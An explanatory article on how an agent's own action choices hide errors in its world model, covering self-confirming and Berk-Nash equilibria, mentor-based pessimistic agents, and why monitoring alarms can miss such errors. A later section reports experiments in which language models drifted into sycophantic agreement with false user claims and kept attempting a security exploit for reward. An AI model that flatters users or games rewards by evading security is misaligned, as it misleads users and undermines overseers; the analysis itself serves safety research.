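# How an agent's own action choices hide or expose errors in its world model

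## What does it mean for an agent to check its own world model?

In artificial intelligence and economics, an agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action, and sees the result. A delivery robot is an agent, and so is a shop that sets its prices each morning. Many agents use a model of how the world responds to their actions to predict the results of several options, then choose the one with the best prediction. An agent usually has to learn this model from experience, and a learned model has errors. The agent discovers some of them quickly, but others can remain for as long as it runs. Whether it discovers an error often depends more on its own behaviour than on the size of the error, because most of what it learns about the model comes from actions it chose using that model.

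This matters for safety because engineers want an agent to notice when its model is failing and call a human. The agent can do that only if the failure shows up in its data.

### The vocabulary

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that researchers agree neither on what a world model is nor on what it should predict. Cohen and Hutter define the term narrowly and exactly in a theoretical paper on cautious agents, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their world model is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far, plus an action, and returns a probability for each observation and reward that could follow. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action given what it has seen. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, treats both as conditional predictions,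 with the policy giving probabilities for actions and the model giving probabilities for their consequences.

An agent can consider several world models at once. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of candidate models and a weight for each. These initial weights are the *prior*. After every step, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The new weights are the *posterior*. The calculation uses only the outcomes of actions the agent took.

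An agent's list of candidate models is *realizable* if it includes the truth and *misspecified* if it doesn't. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) describes a monopolist whose chance of a sale today depends on whether it made one yesterday, but who considers only models without that dependence. More data will sharpen the seller's estimates but never lead it to a model it left off the list. Cohen and Hutter assume a realizable list. They make this assumption easier to accept by allowing an enormous list (roughly, every probabilistic model that a computer could approximate), but no real machine could work through it.

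*Coverage* is how much of the space of situations and actions the agent's data include. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset is limited to that dataset's coverage, while an agent that learns by acting creates its own. One standard measure compares the data with the situations and actions that the best policy would visit. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody can compute this measure exactly from the data, because the best policy isn't known yet.

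A *mentor* is a human or a trusted policy that can choose an action in the agent's place, and *deference* means letting the mentor choose. An agent might defer because it expects the mentor to do better, which is roughly the rule in Cohen and Hutter's design. It might also defer because of an *alarm*, a test on the agent's own record that triggers deference when predictions fail.

### The loop

The agent uses its model to pick an action, then receives an observation and perhaps a reward. It compares the result with its prediction, adjusts its beliefs, and consults the model again. Each pass through this loop gives the agent data about one action in one situation, but no direct evidence of what the other actions would have done.

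A weather forecaster finds out whether it rained no matter what the forecast was. Esponda and Pouzo call such data exogenous because the learner has no influence on them. A diner's data about restaurants are endogenous because they depend on where the diner chooses to eat. A diner who stops going to a restaurant because the food seemed bad learns nothing more about it, so the low opinion persists even if the cook has improved.

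### How much evidence a record holds

We can calculate exactly how strongly an agent's record favors the true environment over a candidate model. The calculation uses two probabilities for the full history of actions and outcomes, the first under the true environment and the second under the candidate. The logarithm of the first divided by the second is the truth's *log-likelihood lead* over the candidate, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A lead of 4.6 nats means that the history is about 100 times as probable under the truth, so an agent that began with even odds between the two would now hold odds of about 100 to 1 in favor of the truth.

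The probability of a history is a product with two factors for each step, the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the environment then produces the outcome. When we divide the history's probability under the true environment by its probability under the agent's model, the policy's factors cancel because the policy is the same in both. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, write out this cancellation for an arbitrary learning agent. Taking the logarithm then gives a sum with one term per step, the log of the ratio of the outcome's true probability to its predicted probability.

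Now average. Each time the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, the expected size of that term depends only on how the true outcome probabilities for that pair differ from the predicted ones. This expected size is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short. Collecting the visits to each pair gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lead of the truth}] \;=\; \sum_{s,a} \mathbb{E}[N(s,a)] \times \mathrm{KL}\big(\text{true}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,\text{model}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)$$

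where *N(s,a)* counts how often the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. Statisticians have long used this identity for "bandit" problems, in which an agent picks repeatedly among a few options; Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, prove a version. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, shows that it holds however the agent's choices depend on its past, and for any rule about when to stop, so long as the expected running time and the divergences are finite.

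The divergence is the average amount, per observation, by which the true log probability of what happens exceeds the model's. It is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to something that can happen, and a single such event refutes the model. For an action that either succeeds or fails, with true success probability *p* and predicted probability *q*, the divergence equals *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1−*p*) ln((1−*p*)/(1−*q*)). Swapping *p* and *q* generally changes its value.

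Each term in the sum is multiplied by a visit count, so an action that the agent never takes adds no evidence, however wrong the model is about it. Esponda and Pouzo prove a matching result for the long run. They weight each divergence by the share of time the agent spends on that situation and action, and the total is zero exactly when the model is right about the pairs that the agent visits. In their example, if the monopolist never charges the high price, the data do not restrict its belief about sales at that price.

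There are two ways an agent can get evidence about its model's predictions for an action it has never taken. First, the model may link its predictions, so that a mistaken belief about tyre grip makes its forecasts wrong for both gravel and ice. Driving on gravel then gives evidence against its forecasts for ice too. Second, a mentor may take the action on the agent's behalf, which counts as a test if the agent sees the results.

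### The road and the bridge

Suppose a robot carries parcels to a village and can go by road or over a bridge. In its world model, the road has a 60% success rate, which is correct, but its estimate for the bridge may be wrong. The robot takes whichever route has the higher estimated success rate.

In case A, the model puts the chance of a successful bridge crossing at 90%, but the true chance is 20%. The robot crosses. Failure has a 10% chance under the model and a true chance of 80%, so each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by eight, which adds 2.08 nats to the log odds. Each success subtracts 1.50 nats. Since 80% of crossings fail, the average gain is 0.8 × 2.08 − 0.2 × 1.50, or about 1.36 nats per crossing.

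Starting from even odds, the robot needs 4.61 nats of evidence to reach 100 to 1. At an average of 1.36 nats per crossing, that would take 3.4 crossings. The actual average is about 4.1, because the evidence arrives in large steps that overshoot the target. Two failures bring the odds only to 64 to 1, and a third brings them to 512 to 1. The robot passes 100 to 1 on its third or fourth crossing in 82% of runs.

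That count assumes a robot that plans with a single model and tracks the odds separately, dropping the model only when they reach 100 to 1 against it. A robot that planned with its whole posterior would turn back sooner. Suppose it starts with odds of 9 to 1 favouring the 90% figure over the 20% one. Its average estimate for the bridge is then 83%, so it crosses. One failure cuts the estimate to 57%, below the road's 60%, and the robot goes back to the road without settling which figure is right.

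Case B swaps the two figures, so the model gives the bridge a 20% chance of success when the true chance is 90%. Each crossing would now yield about 1.15 nats of evidence against the model on average, and four successes in a row would favor the truth over the model by 410 to 1. But the robot never crosses the bridge. It takes the road, which has a 60% chance of success in both the model and the true environment. Each road trip's outcome is therefore equally probable under either, and no number of trips changes the odds.

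| | Case A: overrated bridge | Case B: underrated bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge in the model | 90% | 20% |
| Bridge in truth | 20% | 90% |
| Route taken at first | bridge | road |
| Evidence per crossing | 1.36 nats | 1.15 nats |
| Evidence collected | 4.6 nats after about four crossings | none |
| Success rate lost to the error | 40 points per trip, until the robot drops the model | 30 points per trip, indefinitely |

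Boone and Maillard derive an inequality that limits what any test can detect from the same record. Suppose an alarm should sound with probability 95% when the bridge's true figure is 20% (its *power*), but with probability only 1% when the 90% figure is right. The inequality then requires at least 4.2 nats of expected evidence, or about three crossings on average, whatever statistic the alarm uses. For the underrated bridge, the record of road trips provides zero expected evidence, so by the same inequality any alarm based on that record sounds exactly as often when the bridge figure is right as when it is off by 70 points.

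### Why the two errors fare differently

An agent that acts on its world model tends to expose the model's overestimates, because it tries the actions that look good and records the disappointing results. Underestimates tend to persist, because they keep the agent away from the only data that could correct them. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) discusses the same pattern in human learning as the "hot stove effect".

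Agents only tend to correct overestimates and keep underestimates, because whether an agent tries an action depends on how the action ranks against the alternatives. If the model had given the bridge 70% when the truth was 90%, the robot would still have crossed and corrected the underestimate, but slowly. Each crossing gives an average of 0.12 nats of evidence for 90% over 70%, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 40 crossings. If the model had given the bridge 50% when the truth was 20%, the overestimate would have survived, because the robot would still have chosen the road. That error has no effect while the road is open, but it starts to matter when the road closes.

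The bias can appear even if the agent doesn't avoid an option completely. Denrell gives the example of a learner who samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the first two average above zero and only one more if they don't. The payoffs have a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, but the learner's final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time. This happens because a good start is diluted by ten more samples and a bad start by only one. Careful Bayesian updating removes the bias on average across learners, but with normally distributed payoffs and priors, most learners' estimates still end up below the prior mean whenever better first impressions lead to more sampling. The bias in simple averages fades as samples accumulate, but an agent that has stopped choosing the option gets no more samples.

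An agent's design can push it towards either kind of error. A pessimistic agent, which picks the policy with the best worst case over the models it finds plausible, is prone to avoid good options. A planner that searches many options for the highest predicted reward will often choose ones its model overrates, a tendency researchers call model exploitation.

The robot that underrates the bridge has now made a thousand trips by road. About 600 succeeded, as its model predicted, so its self-check raised no alarm. A robot with a correct figure for the bridge would have the same record after the same trips, so the lack of an alarm doesn't show that the figure is correct.

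## Why do errors about untried actions stay hidden?

An agent may never try an action because it is short-sighted, but even an agent that plans ahead may not test the action enough to learn the truth. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) models a shop that chooses among a few prices and plans optimally over an unlimited future. Even if the true model is among its candidates and it updates its beliefs perfectly, the shop may settle permanently on the wrong price and never learn what its customers will pay.

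### Giving up on the better price

Suppose a shop sells at most one item a day, at either $5 or $10. It knows that at $5 the item sells on 60% of days, bringing in an average of $3 a day. It has two models of what happens at $10. In the optimistic model, which is the true one, the item sells on half of all days, bringing in an average of $5 a day. In the pessimistic model, it never sells. The shop initially considers the two models equally likely, and it values a dollar tomorrow at 90 cents today.

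On these beliefs the $10 price earns an expected $2.50 a day, so a short-sighted shop would never try it. A shop that plans ahead does try it, because one sale would refute the pessimistic model, and the shop could then expect $5 a day from the $10 price. If the first day passes without a sale, the shop's belief in the optimistic model falls from 50% to 33%, and it tries again. After a second day without a sale, the belief falls to 20% and the shop gives up, because one more trial would be worth $29.80 in discounted revenue, less than the $30 from charging $5 for ever.

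Even when $10 is the better price, two blank days in a row happen 25% of the time. The shop then loses $2 a day indefinitely, with 80% confidence in a false model. A more patient shop, which values tomorrow's dollar at 99 cents, gives up only after six blank days, which happens 1.6% of the time. More patience reduces the risk further, but some risk remains if the shop discounts the future at all. Still, no other policy does better on average over the two models, because every extra trial wastes a day if the pessimistic model is true.

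In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) treated the problem much more generally and proved that the agent's beliefs converge under broad conditions, but not necessarily to the truth. The optimal policy leads to complete learning in only some problems. An agent can also get stuck repeating one action. McLennan (1984) studied this with two candidate demand curves that cross. Both curves predict the same sales at the price where they cross, so a seller who settles there stops learning which one is right.

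Much simpler learners get stuck too, through the hot stove effect. Denrell and March named it in 2001 after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. For example, a learner with no prior and no plan might have a familiar option that succeeds half the time, and try a new one for as long as the new one's successes at least equal its failures. If the new option succeeds only 40% of the time, the learner always drops it eventually, after five tries on average. If the new option succeeds 60% of the time, the learner still drops it in two cases out of three, often on the first try.

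### Self-confirming equilibrium

The shop that has given up on $10 is in a *self-confirming equilibrium*, a concept that Fudenberg and Levine developed in 1993. Battigalli had introduced it in 1987 under another name. For a single agent that settles on one action, the definition has two conditions:

1. The action is the best one given the agent's belief.
2. Every model to which the agent still gives weight predicts the true distribution of outcomes for that action.

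Neither condition requires the agent to be right about anything else. The shop charges $5, which is the better price for an agent that assigns the optimistic model a probability of only 20%. Both of its models predict sales on 60% of days at $5, and the shop does make sales on 60% of days, so an alarm based on those sales could only go off by chance.

In their survey *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Esponda and Pouzo (2026) stress that these errors can stay hidden even when the agent's list of models includes the true one, because the agent may lack the data to pick it out. They also report that if a forward-looking agent's mix of actions settles down, and its best-fitting models agree about the actions it still takes, then that mix would also suit an agent that cared only about today. So patience affects how likely an agent is to get stuck, but it doesn't add to the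 mixes of actions an agent can get stuck on.

Better feedback can remove some of these errors. Our shop could learn about the $10 price without charging it by asking each customer who buys at $5 whether they would have paid $10. If the optimistic model is true, five buyers in six would honestly say yes, and the first yes would refute the pessimistic model.

In the ETH Zürich master's thesis *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) proves that when players fear that all their models are wrong, more informative feedback shrinks the set of action combinations that can persist in equilibrium. Greater aversion to uncertainty has no dependable effect on this set in general, but it does under two further assumptions. This suggests that engineers can more safely rely on giving an agent more to observe than on making it more cautious.

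### When every candidate is wrong

If the true model isn't among the agent's candidates, there may be no candidate that fits the results of even the actions it takes. Berk (1966) showed that a Bayesian's beliefs then concentrate on the candidates closest to the truth in KL divergence. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended this to agents whose actions determine their data.

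Let *σ(a)* be the share of the time that the agent takes action *a*. Write *Q* for the true distribution of outcomes and *Q*<sub>θ</sub> for the one that candidate model θ predicts. The candidates that fit the agent's data best are

$$\Theta(\sigma)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{a}\sigma(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big)$$

The mix *σ* is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if some belief that puts all its weight on these candidates makes every action in the mix optimal. The agent's behaviour determines which model fits best, and that behaviour must be optimal under that model. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of Bayesian agents converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

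In one example, a seller can charge $2 or $10. True sales average 34 units at $2 and 2 units at $10, with a standard deviation of one unit. The seller believes that average sales equal *a* − *b* × price, with *a* between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5. The true values, *a* = 42 and *b* = 4, are both outside the seller's ranges.

If the seller always charged $2, the best-fitting candidate would predict revenue of $100 at a price of $10, so the seller would raise the price, although actual revenue at $10 is $20. If the seller always charged $10, every best-fitting candidate would predict higher revenue at $2, so the seller would lower the price. The only equilibrium is a mix of the two prices, in which the seller believes that *a* is 40 and *b* is 10/3.

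| | Price $2 | Price $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of periods | 35 in 36 | 1 in 36 |
| Predicted sales | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| True average sales | 34 | 2 |
| Predicted revenue | $66.67 | $66.67 |
| True average revenue | $68 | $20 |

This seller's predictions are wrong at both prices, and an alarm that compared them with actual sales would soon go off. When the seller charges $10, sales fall short of the prediction by an average of 4.7 standard deviations. Across the mix of prices, the log-likelihood ratio favoring the true model over the seller's grows by an average of 0.52 nats per period, enough to reach odds of 100 to 1 in about nine periods.

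The seller doesn't run that comparison, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidate models with one another. It moves weight to the least bad model, even if that model is poor. The 2026 survey acknowledges that the agents in the work it covers never consider that their model might be wrong. Other economists have since studied agents that test their model and switch to another.

Some Berk-Nash equilibria, however, leave no such evidence. If an agent takes only one action, one of its candidate models may fit that action's outcomes exactly, even if every candidate is wrong about the other actions. The agent's record is then as uninformative as the shop's. An alarm can work only if the model fits imperfectly on the actions the agent takes, and that fit can be perfect in either kind of equilibrium.

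### Exploring at random with the wrong models

One remedy for giving up too early is to keep some randomness in the agent's choices, as the popular algorithm *Thompson sampling* does. At each step, it draws one model at random, with probabilities equal to the agent's current beliefs, and takes the action that is best under that model. After two days without a sale, our shop would still charge $10 about one day in five. If the optimistic model were true, the shop would eventually make a sale at that price.

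That works because the true model is on the shop's list. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) studied Thompson sampling with two candidate models that may both be wrong. One of their applications is a seller who misjudges how strongly customers react to price. The table below gives numbers for this case, with two candidate models and two possible markets. Sales again vary with a standard deviation of one unit.

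| | Average sales at $4 | Average sales at $6 |
|---|---|---|
| High-demand model (recommends $6) | 16 | 12 |
| Low-demand model (recommends $4) | 8 | 4 |
| Truth in market 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Truth in market 2 | 13 | 7 |

In market 1, a seller who charges $4 sells about 11 units, which is closer to the 8 predicted by the low-demand model than to the 16 predicted by the high-demand model. The seller therefore becomes more confident in the low-demand model, which recommends charging $4. Charging $6 likewise makes the seller more confident in the high-demand model, which recommends $6. Chance early results determine which model the seller settles on, and the seller then charges that model's price permanently. If sellers start out considering the two models equally likely, half of them end up charging $4 and earning $44 a period instead of $54.

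In market 2, charging $4 brings sales of about 13, which favours the high-demand model, so the seller raises the price to $6. Charging $6 brings sales of about 7, which favours the low-demand model, so the seller returns to $4. It keeps switching between the two prices forever, however much data it collects, and earns an average of $5 a period less than if it always charged $4.

Dai and colleagues prove that, ties aside, the only other possibility when the two models recommend different actions is that one model fits better under both actions, and the agent settles on that model. Which case applies depends on the truth and the two models, and the same three cases would arise under other rules for choosing actions from the posterior. With longer lists of wrong models, Dai and colleagues expect agents to settle on one or a few of them more often than to keep cycling through them all.

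The pattern in market 1 has been called "self-confirming", but it isn't a self-confirming equilibrium in Fudenberg and Levine's sense, because the seller who settles on $4 expects to sell 8 units and sells 11. That gap of three standard deviations gives 4.5 nats of evidence per period, enough to bring the odds against the seller's model close to 100 to 1 after one period. The algorithm's exploration already supplies enough data to reject both models, but the seller has no test that can reject both.

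### Do language models fall into these traps?

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies Berk-Nash equilibrium, and a looser relative called rationalizability, to language models. One of its cases is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In this case, a language model can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them, and then it receives approval or doesn't. Its world model contains a single number, θ. It expects approval with probability θ when it agrees and 1 − θ when it corrects, so it can't represent users who tend to approve of both.

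Suppose users approve of 60% of agreeing replies and 90% of corrections. An agent that always agrees estimates θ as 0.6. It infers that users would approve of only 40% of corrections, so it keeps agreeing. If it corrected users more than one time in five, the best-fitting θ would drop below 0.5, making honesty look better. Honesty is optimal under a correct world model whenever users approve of corrections more often than agreement, but under the faulty model it is the only stable outcome if users approve of more than half of corrections and less than half of agreeing replies.

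This trap is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. No alarm that monitors the agent's record could detect it, because the agent expects 60% approval and gets 60%, and its error concerns only the corrections it never makes.

Xu and colleagues tested six language models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the first experiment, a user stated something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user. The prompt told the model to maximise a user satisfaction score and to learn from which past choices had earned reward. Xu and colleagues varied how often the user approved of agreement and of correction, over a 10 × 10 grid. Each run lasted 50 steps, and the model saw only the latest ten. They measured how often the model agreed in the final fifth of the run, and how often it switched between agreeing and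 correcting.

The results broadly matched the predicted pattern. The models were mostly honest when corrections had a high approval rate and agreement had a low one, and mostly sycophantic when the rates were reversed. When both rates were high, runs with the same settings ended with different behavior. The models switched between honesty and sycophancy most often when both rates were low.

The experiment can't rule out models that assume a correct world model, although the paper states that its evidence "definitively rules out standard equilibrium models", which are models of that kind. Suppose a learner tracks the two approval rates separately, as a correct world model would, and initially guesses 50% for each. If it always picks the action with the higher estimate and remembers only ten steps, it will stick with whichever action happens to get approved more than half the time. If neither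 does, it will keep switching. Incomplete learning alone therefore produces much the same pattern. The researchers recorded only the tested models' choices. To tell the two explanations apart, they would also have needed to find out what approval rate those models predicted for the action they weren't taking.

In the second experiment, on deception, a model could report honestly for 10 points or attempt an exploit that earned 100 points if it succeeded and lost 100 if security caught it. The exploit is worth attempting only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. The researchers used prompts to give the models different beliefs about that chance. Models with the overconfident prompt kept attempting the exploit in nearly every step, even when capture was certain. Xu and colleagues present this as proof that evidence can't correct a flawed prior.

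But the prompt told those models that the risk was below 10% and that they "rarely update this belief, even after failures". The lock-in therefore shows that language models can follow such an instruction, not that they have rigid beliefs of their own. This trap would also be easy to detect. Capture was certain, but under the models' belief two captures in a row had a probability of at most 1%, so a simple alarm could have gone off after the second attempt.

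A third group of models had instructions to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. They attempted the exploit at intermediate rates, and less often as the risk rose. The theory allows both actions in this case, so almost no result could have contradicted it.

The pessimistic prompt put the risk above 90% and made safety the top priority. Models that received it almost never attempted the exploit, even when the true risk was zero. Xu and colleagues call this "robust safety" and recommend designing agents that can't represent a low risk. Within the game, that prevents the exploit. But reporting always earns 10 points, whatever the true risk, so a model that only reports gets no evidence about whether its pessimism is justified.

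## What does a pessimistic agent with a mentor never find out?

In the experiment on deception, the language models with the pessimistic prompt were cautious because the prompt instructed them to be. Cohen and Hutter designed an agent whose caution comes from the way it plans, and they proved what that caution achieves. They wanted it to avoid disasters nobody had thought to describe to it. Any untried action could cause one, so the agent assumes the worst about new actions and relies on a mentor to try them.

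### How the agent chooses

At each step, the agent goes through the following procedure:

1. It updates the weight of each world model by Bayes' rule. It also keeps a weighted list of *mentor-models*, which are guesses about the mentor's policy, and updates these whenever the mentor has acted.
2. It ranks the world models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%.
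3. For each policy it could follow, it calculates the expected reward under each of these top models and keeps the lowest figure. It plans to follow the policy whose lowest figure is highest. That figure is the *pessimistic value*.
4. It draws one world model and one mentor-model at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and calculates what the mentor would earn if both were right. If this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise the agent follows its plan.

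The third step in symbols, with *V* for the expected reward of policy π under model ν and *M* for the set of top models at time *t*, is

$$\pi^{\beta}_t=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in M^{\beta}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment never gives a reward of exactly 0, though some of the agent's models may predict that it will.

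Suppose the parcel robot from earlier is in a world where trips succeed 60% of the time by road and 90% by bridge. A successful trip earns a reward of 1 and a failed trip earns 0.1, so the average reward is 0.64 by road and 0.91 by bridge. The robot gives 99% weight to the true model and 1% to a doom model, which agrees with the true one except that it predicts zero reward forever once anyone crosses the bridge.

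With β at 95%, the true model alone passes the threshold, so the robot ignores the doom model and crosses. With β at 99.5%, it has to consider both models. In the worst case, crossing is worth 0 and always taking the road is worth 0.64, so it takes the road. An ordinary Bayesian agent, which averages over its models, would value the bridge at about 0.90 and cross at once.

Whether the cautious robot learns anything more depends on its mentor. Suppose it considers two models of its mentor equally likely, one that always crosses and one that always takes the road, and draws the random margin evenly from 0 to 2, as in Cohen and Hutter's example. It will then call the mentor on about 6.7% of trips, so the first call comes after about 15 trips on average.

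If the mentor crosses, the trip earns at least 0.1 where the doom model predicted 0. That refutes the doom model, and the robot uses the bridge from then on. If the mentor takes the road, the robot concludes that the mentor always will, so it expects no gain from calling and never calls again. It takes the road forever, earning 0.64 a trip instead of 0.91, and the doom model's weight stays at 1%.

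### What the agent is guaranteed to do

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's lists include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy earns at least as much in the long run as the mentor's would, and the probability of calling the mentor falls towards zero. The robot that stays on the road satisfies both results, because its mentor takes the road too. Neither result gives a time by which this must happen, and Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general.

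Both results rest on a lemma about prediction. If the true environment has some prior weight, every other model either comes to make the same predictions about what the agent will observe or loses all its weight. The top models therefore eventually predict correctly, but only for the policy the agent follows. The same limitation applies to AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that AIXI learns the value of the actions it takes but generally not of those it doesn't.

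The main safety result is the *Probably Respecting Precedent* theorem. It covers any event that hasn't happened yet and that a program can recognise, within a set computing budget, from the history and the next action. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause such an event before the mentor has. The designers don't have to know which event they are worried about. If the event is a catastrophe that the mentor would never cause, it will probably never happen.

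The theorem also implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action its mentor would have no chance of taking, provided a program within the budget can recognise such actions. The mentor's habits therefore limit what the agent's own record can cover.

### A false model that keeps the agent safe

The proof uses a general version of the doom model. If μ is the true environment and *E* is the event, the model μ<sub>E</sub> copies μ until *E* happens and then gives zero reward forever. The agent's list contains every model within the computing budget, and recognising *E* takes little extra computation, so the list also contains μ<sub>E</sub>. Let *c*<sub>E</sub> be the prior weight of μ<sub>E</sub> divided by the prior weight of μ.

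Until *E* happens, μ and μ<sub>E</sub> give the same probability to everything the agent sees. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor at every step, so their ratio never changes:

$$w(\mu_E \mid \text{history}) = c_E \times w(\mu \mid \text{history})$$

In any history without *E*, then, the truth and μ<sub>E</sub> have exactly the same likelihood, so the agent gets no evidence against μ<sub>E</sub> however long it avoids *E*.

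If β is close enough to 1, μ<sub>E</sub> is among the top models, so any policy that brings about *E* has a worst-case value of zero. If some other policy has a worst-case value above zero, the agent prefers it. If none does, the pessimistic value is zero and the agent calls the mentor. In both cases, the agent does not bring about *E* itself.

The last step is to show that μ<sub>E</sub> stays among the top models. A run of unlikely outcomes can lower the weight of μ<sub>E</sub>, even though it is the true model. But one divided by that weight is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Doob's inequality therefore limits how far the weight can fall. For example, the chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%.

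The model μ<sub>E</sub> is false, because the true environment never gives zero reward. The first occurrence of *E* would immediately refute it. The agent's safety therefore depends on a hypothesis it never tests. The same argument applies whether *E* is a catastrophe or a useful shortcut.

Leike and Hutter had used almost the same device five years earlier to show how badly a Bayesian agent can behave. Given an arbitrary computable policy, their *dogmatic prior* puts most of its weight on a model that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever after the first departure. AIXI with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects more than a small threshold reward from it, and the zero-reward model never loses weight. If the threshold is 1% of the maximum reward, their construction gives that model about 99% of the agent's belief. For a pessimistic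 agent, any weight above 1 − β is enough.

### How much pessimism the guarantee needs

The theorem comes with a formula. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where *w*(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. Suppose that *w*(μ) is 0.01 and *c*<sub>E</sub> is 0.001, so that μ<sub>E</sub> starts with a weight of one in 100,000. A 99% guarantee has to allow for a hundredfold fall in that weight, so 1 − β can be at most one in ten million. The agent must plan for the worst case over models that cover 99.99999% of its belief.

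Cohen and Hutter suggest raising *w*(μ) by letting the mentor act alone for a while before the agent starts. In this example, that could at best raise *w*(μ) from 0.01 to nearly 1, which would relax the requirement to about one in 100,000. Letting the mentor act first wouldn't change *c*<sub>E</sub>, because a mentor who avoids *E* supplies no evidence against μ<sub>E</sub> either.

A value of 0.001 for *c*<sub>E</sub> is also high. One common prior, described by Leike and Hutter, halves a model's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that produces it. Under that prior, 0.001 corresponds to an event that a program needs only about ten extra bits to recognise, little more than one typed character. For an event that takes 40 bits, *c*<sub>E</sub> is about 10<sup>−12</sup>, and 1 − β would have to be about 10<sup>−16</sup>. Designers who can't describe the catastrophe can't calculate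 *c*<sub>E</sub>, so they would have to guess how many bits the catastrophe takes.

Such extreme settings make the agent less useful. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent with β at 99% should often outperform a human, because people miss many patterns that their observations make 99% certain. But with 1 − β at one in ten million, the agent would need to be 99.99999% certain, which takes 16.1 nats of evidence starting from even odds, compared with 4.6 for 99%. The agent can collect that much evidence about actions that it or its mentor takes, but it may get none about other actions. Cohen and Hutter also mention experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which planning for the worst outcome did more harm than good.

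### A mentor who flips a coin

The agent can still improve on its mentor when the mentor has tried all the options. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the two actions are heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so it earns 0.75 on average. Since the mentor has shown that neither action is ruinous, the agent can favour heads. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half, however close β is to 1.

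Let *E* be the moment when the statistician becomes 99% sure of a bias. A mentor acting alone would probably never cause *E*, but with the agent in charge, *E* is certain to happen eventually. Yet the precedent theorem implies that, for β close to 1, the agent probably won't take the action that completes *E*, so the mentor must usually take it. The agent's preference for heads brings the count near the threshold, and then one of the mentor's tosses crosses it.

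So the mentor has to avoid causing a catastrophe both when it works alone and when it acts in situations that the agent has created, which the mentor might never have reached by itself.

### If the truth isn't on the list

The proof of the precedent theorem assumes in two places that the list is realizable, meaning that it contains μ. First, μ<sub>E</sub> is on the list only because μ is. Second, the martingale argument, which stops the weight of μ<sub>E</sub> from vanishing, works only for the model that generates the data. If μ isn't on the list, *w*(μ) is zero and the formula gives no guarantee.

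The agent might still avoid *E*, because each wrong candidate can have its own doomed copy, and one such copy among the top models is enough to deter the agent. But a wrong candidate can lose all its weight, and then its copy does too. If the new leading candidate's doomed copy has a much smaller share of belief, the agent's worst case may no longer include *E*.

The performance results are also no longer justified, since they depend on the top models converging on the truth. A related proposal has the same weakness. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes blocking an action if its probability of harm is too high under a cautious but plausible theory. The paper compares this to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. If we go by the member who predicts the most harm, we can't underestimate the danger.

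Their bounds also require the true theory to have some prior weight. Bengio and colleagues note that if it has none, belief settles on the wrong theories closest to the truth, as in Berk's result, at least when the data are independent draws. If every theory under consideration is wrong, even the highest prediction of harm among them may be too low.

The guarantee could stop holding without the agent detecting it. If the agent's models are wrong about the actions it takes, its record contains evidence of the error, but the agent, like the misspecified sellers, has no test for it. The rule for calling the mentor isn't such a test, because it compares two forecasts that both come from the agent's own models. Disappointing rewards therefore lead to more calls only if they shift the agent's belief towards models in which the mentor would do better.

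If the models are wrong only about situations the agent hasn't met, the record contains no evidence of their errors. Suppose the bridge is safe at low water but collapses under any load at high water, and none of the robot's models includes the water level. The mentor knows the danger and crosses only at low water. The robot sees many crossings and correctly learns that 90% of crossings like these succeed.

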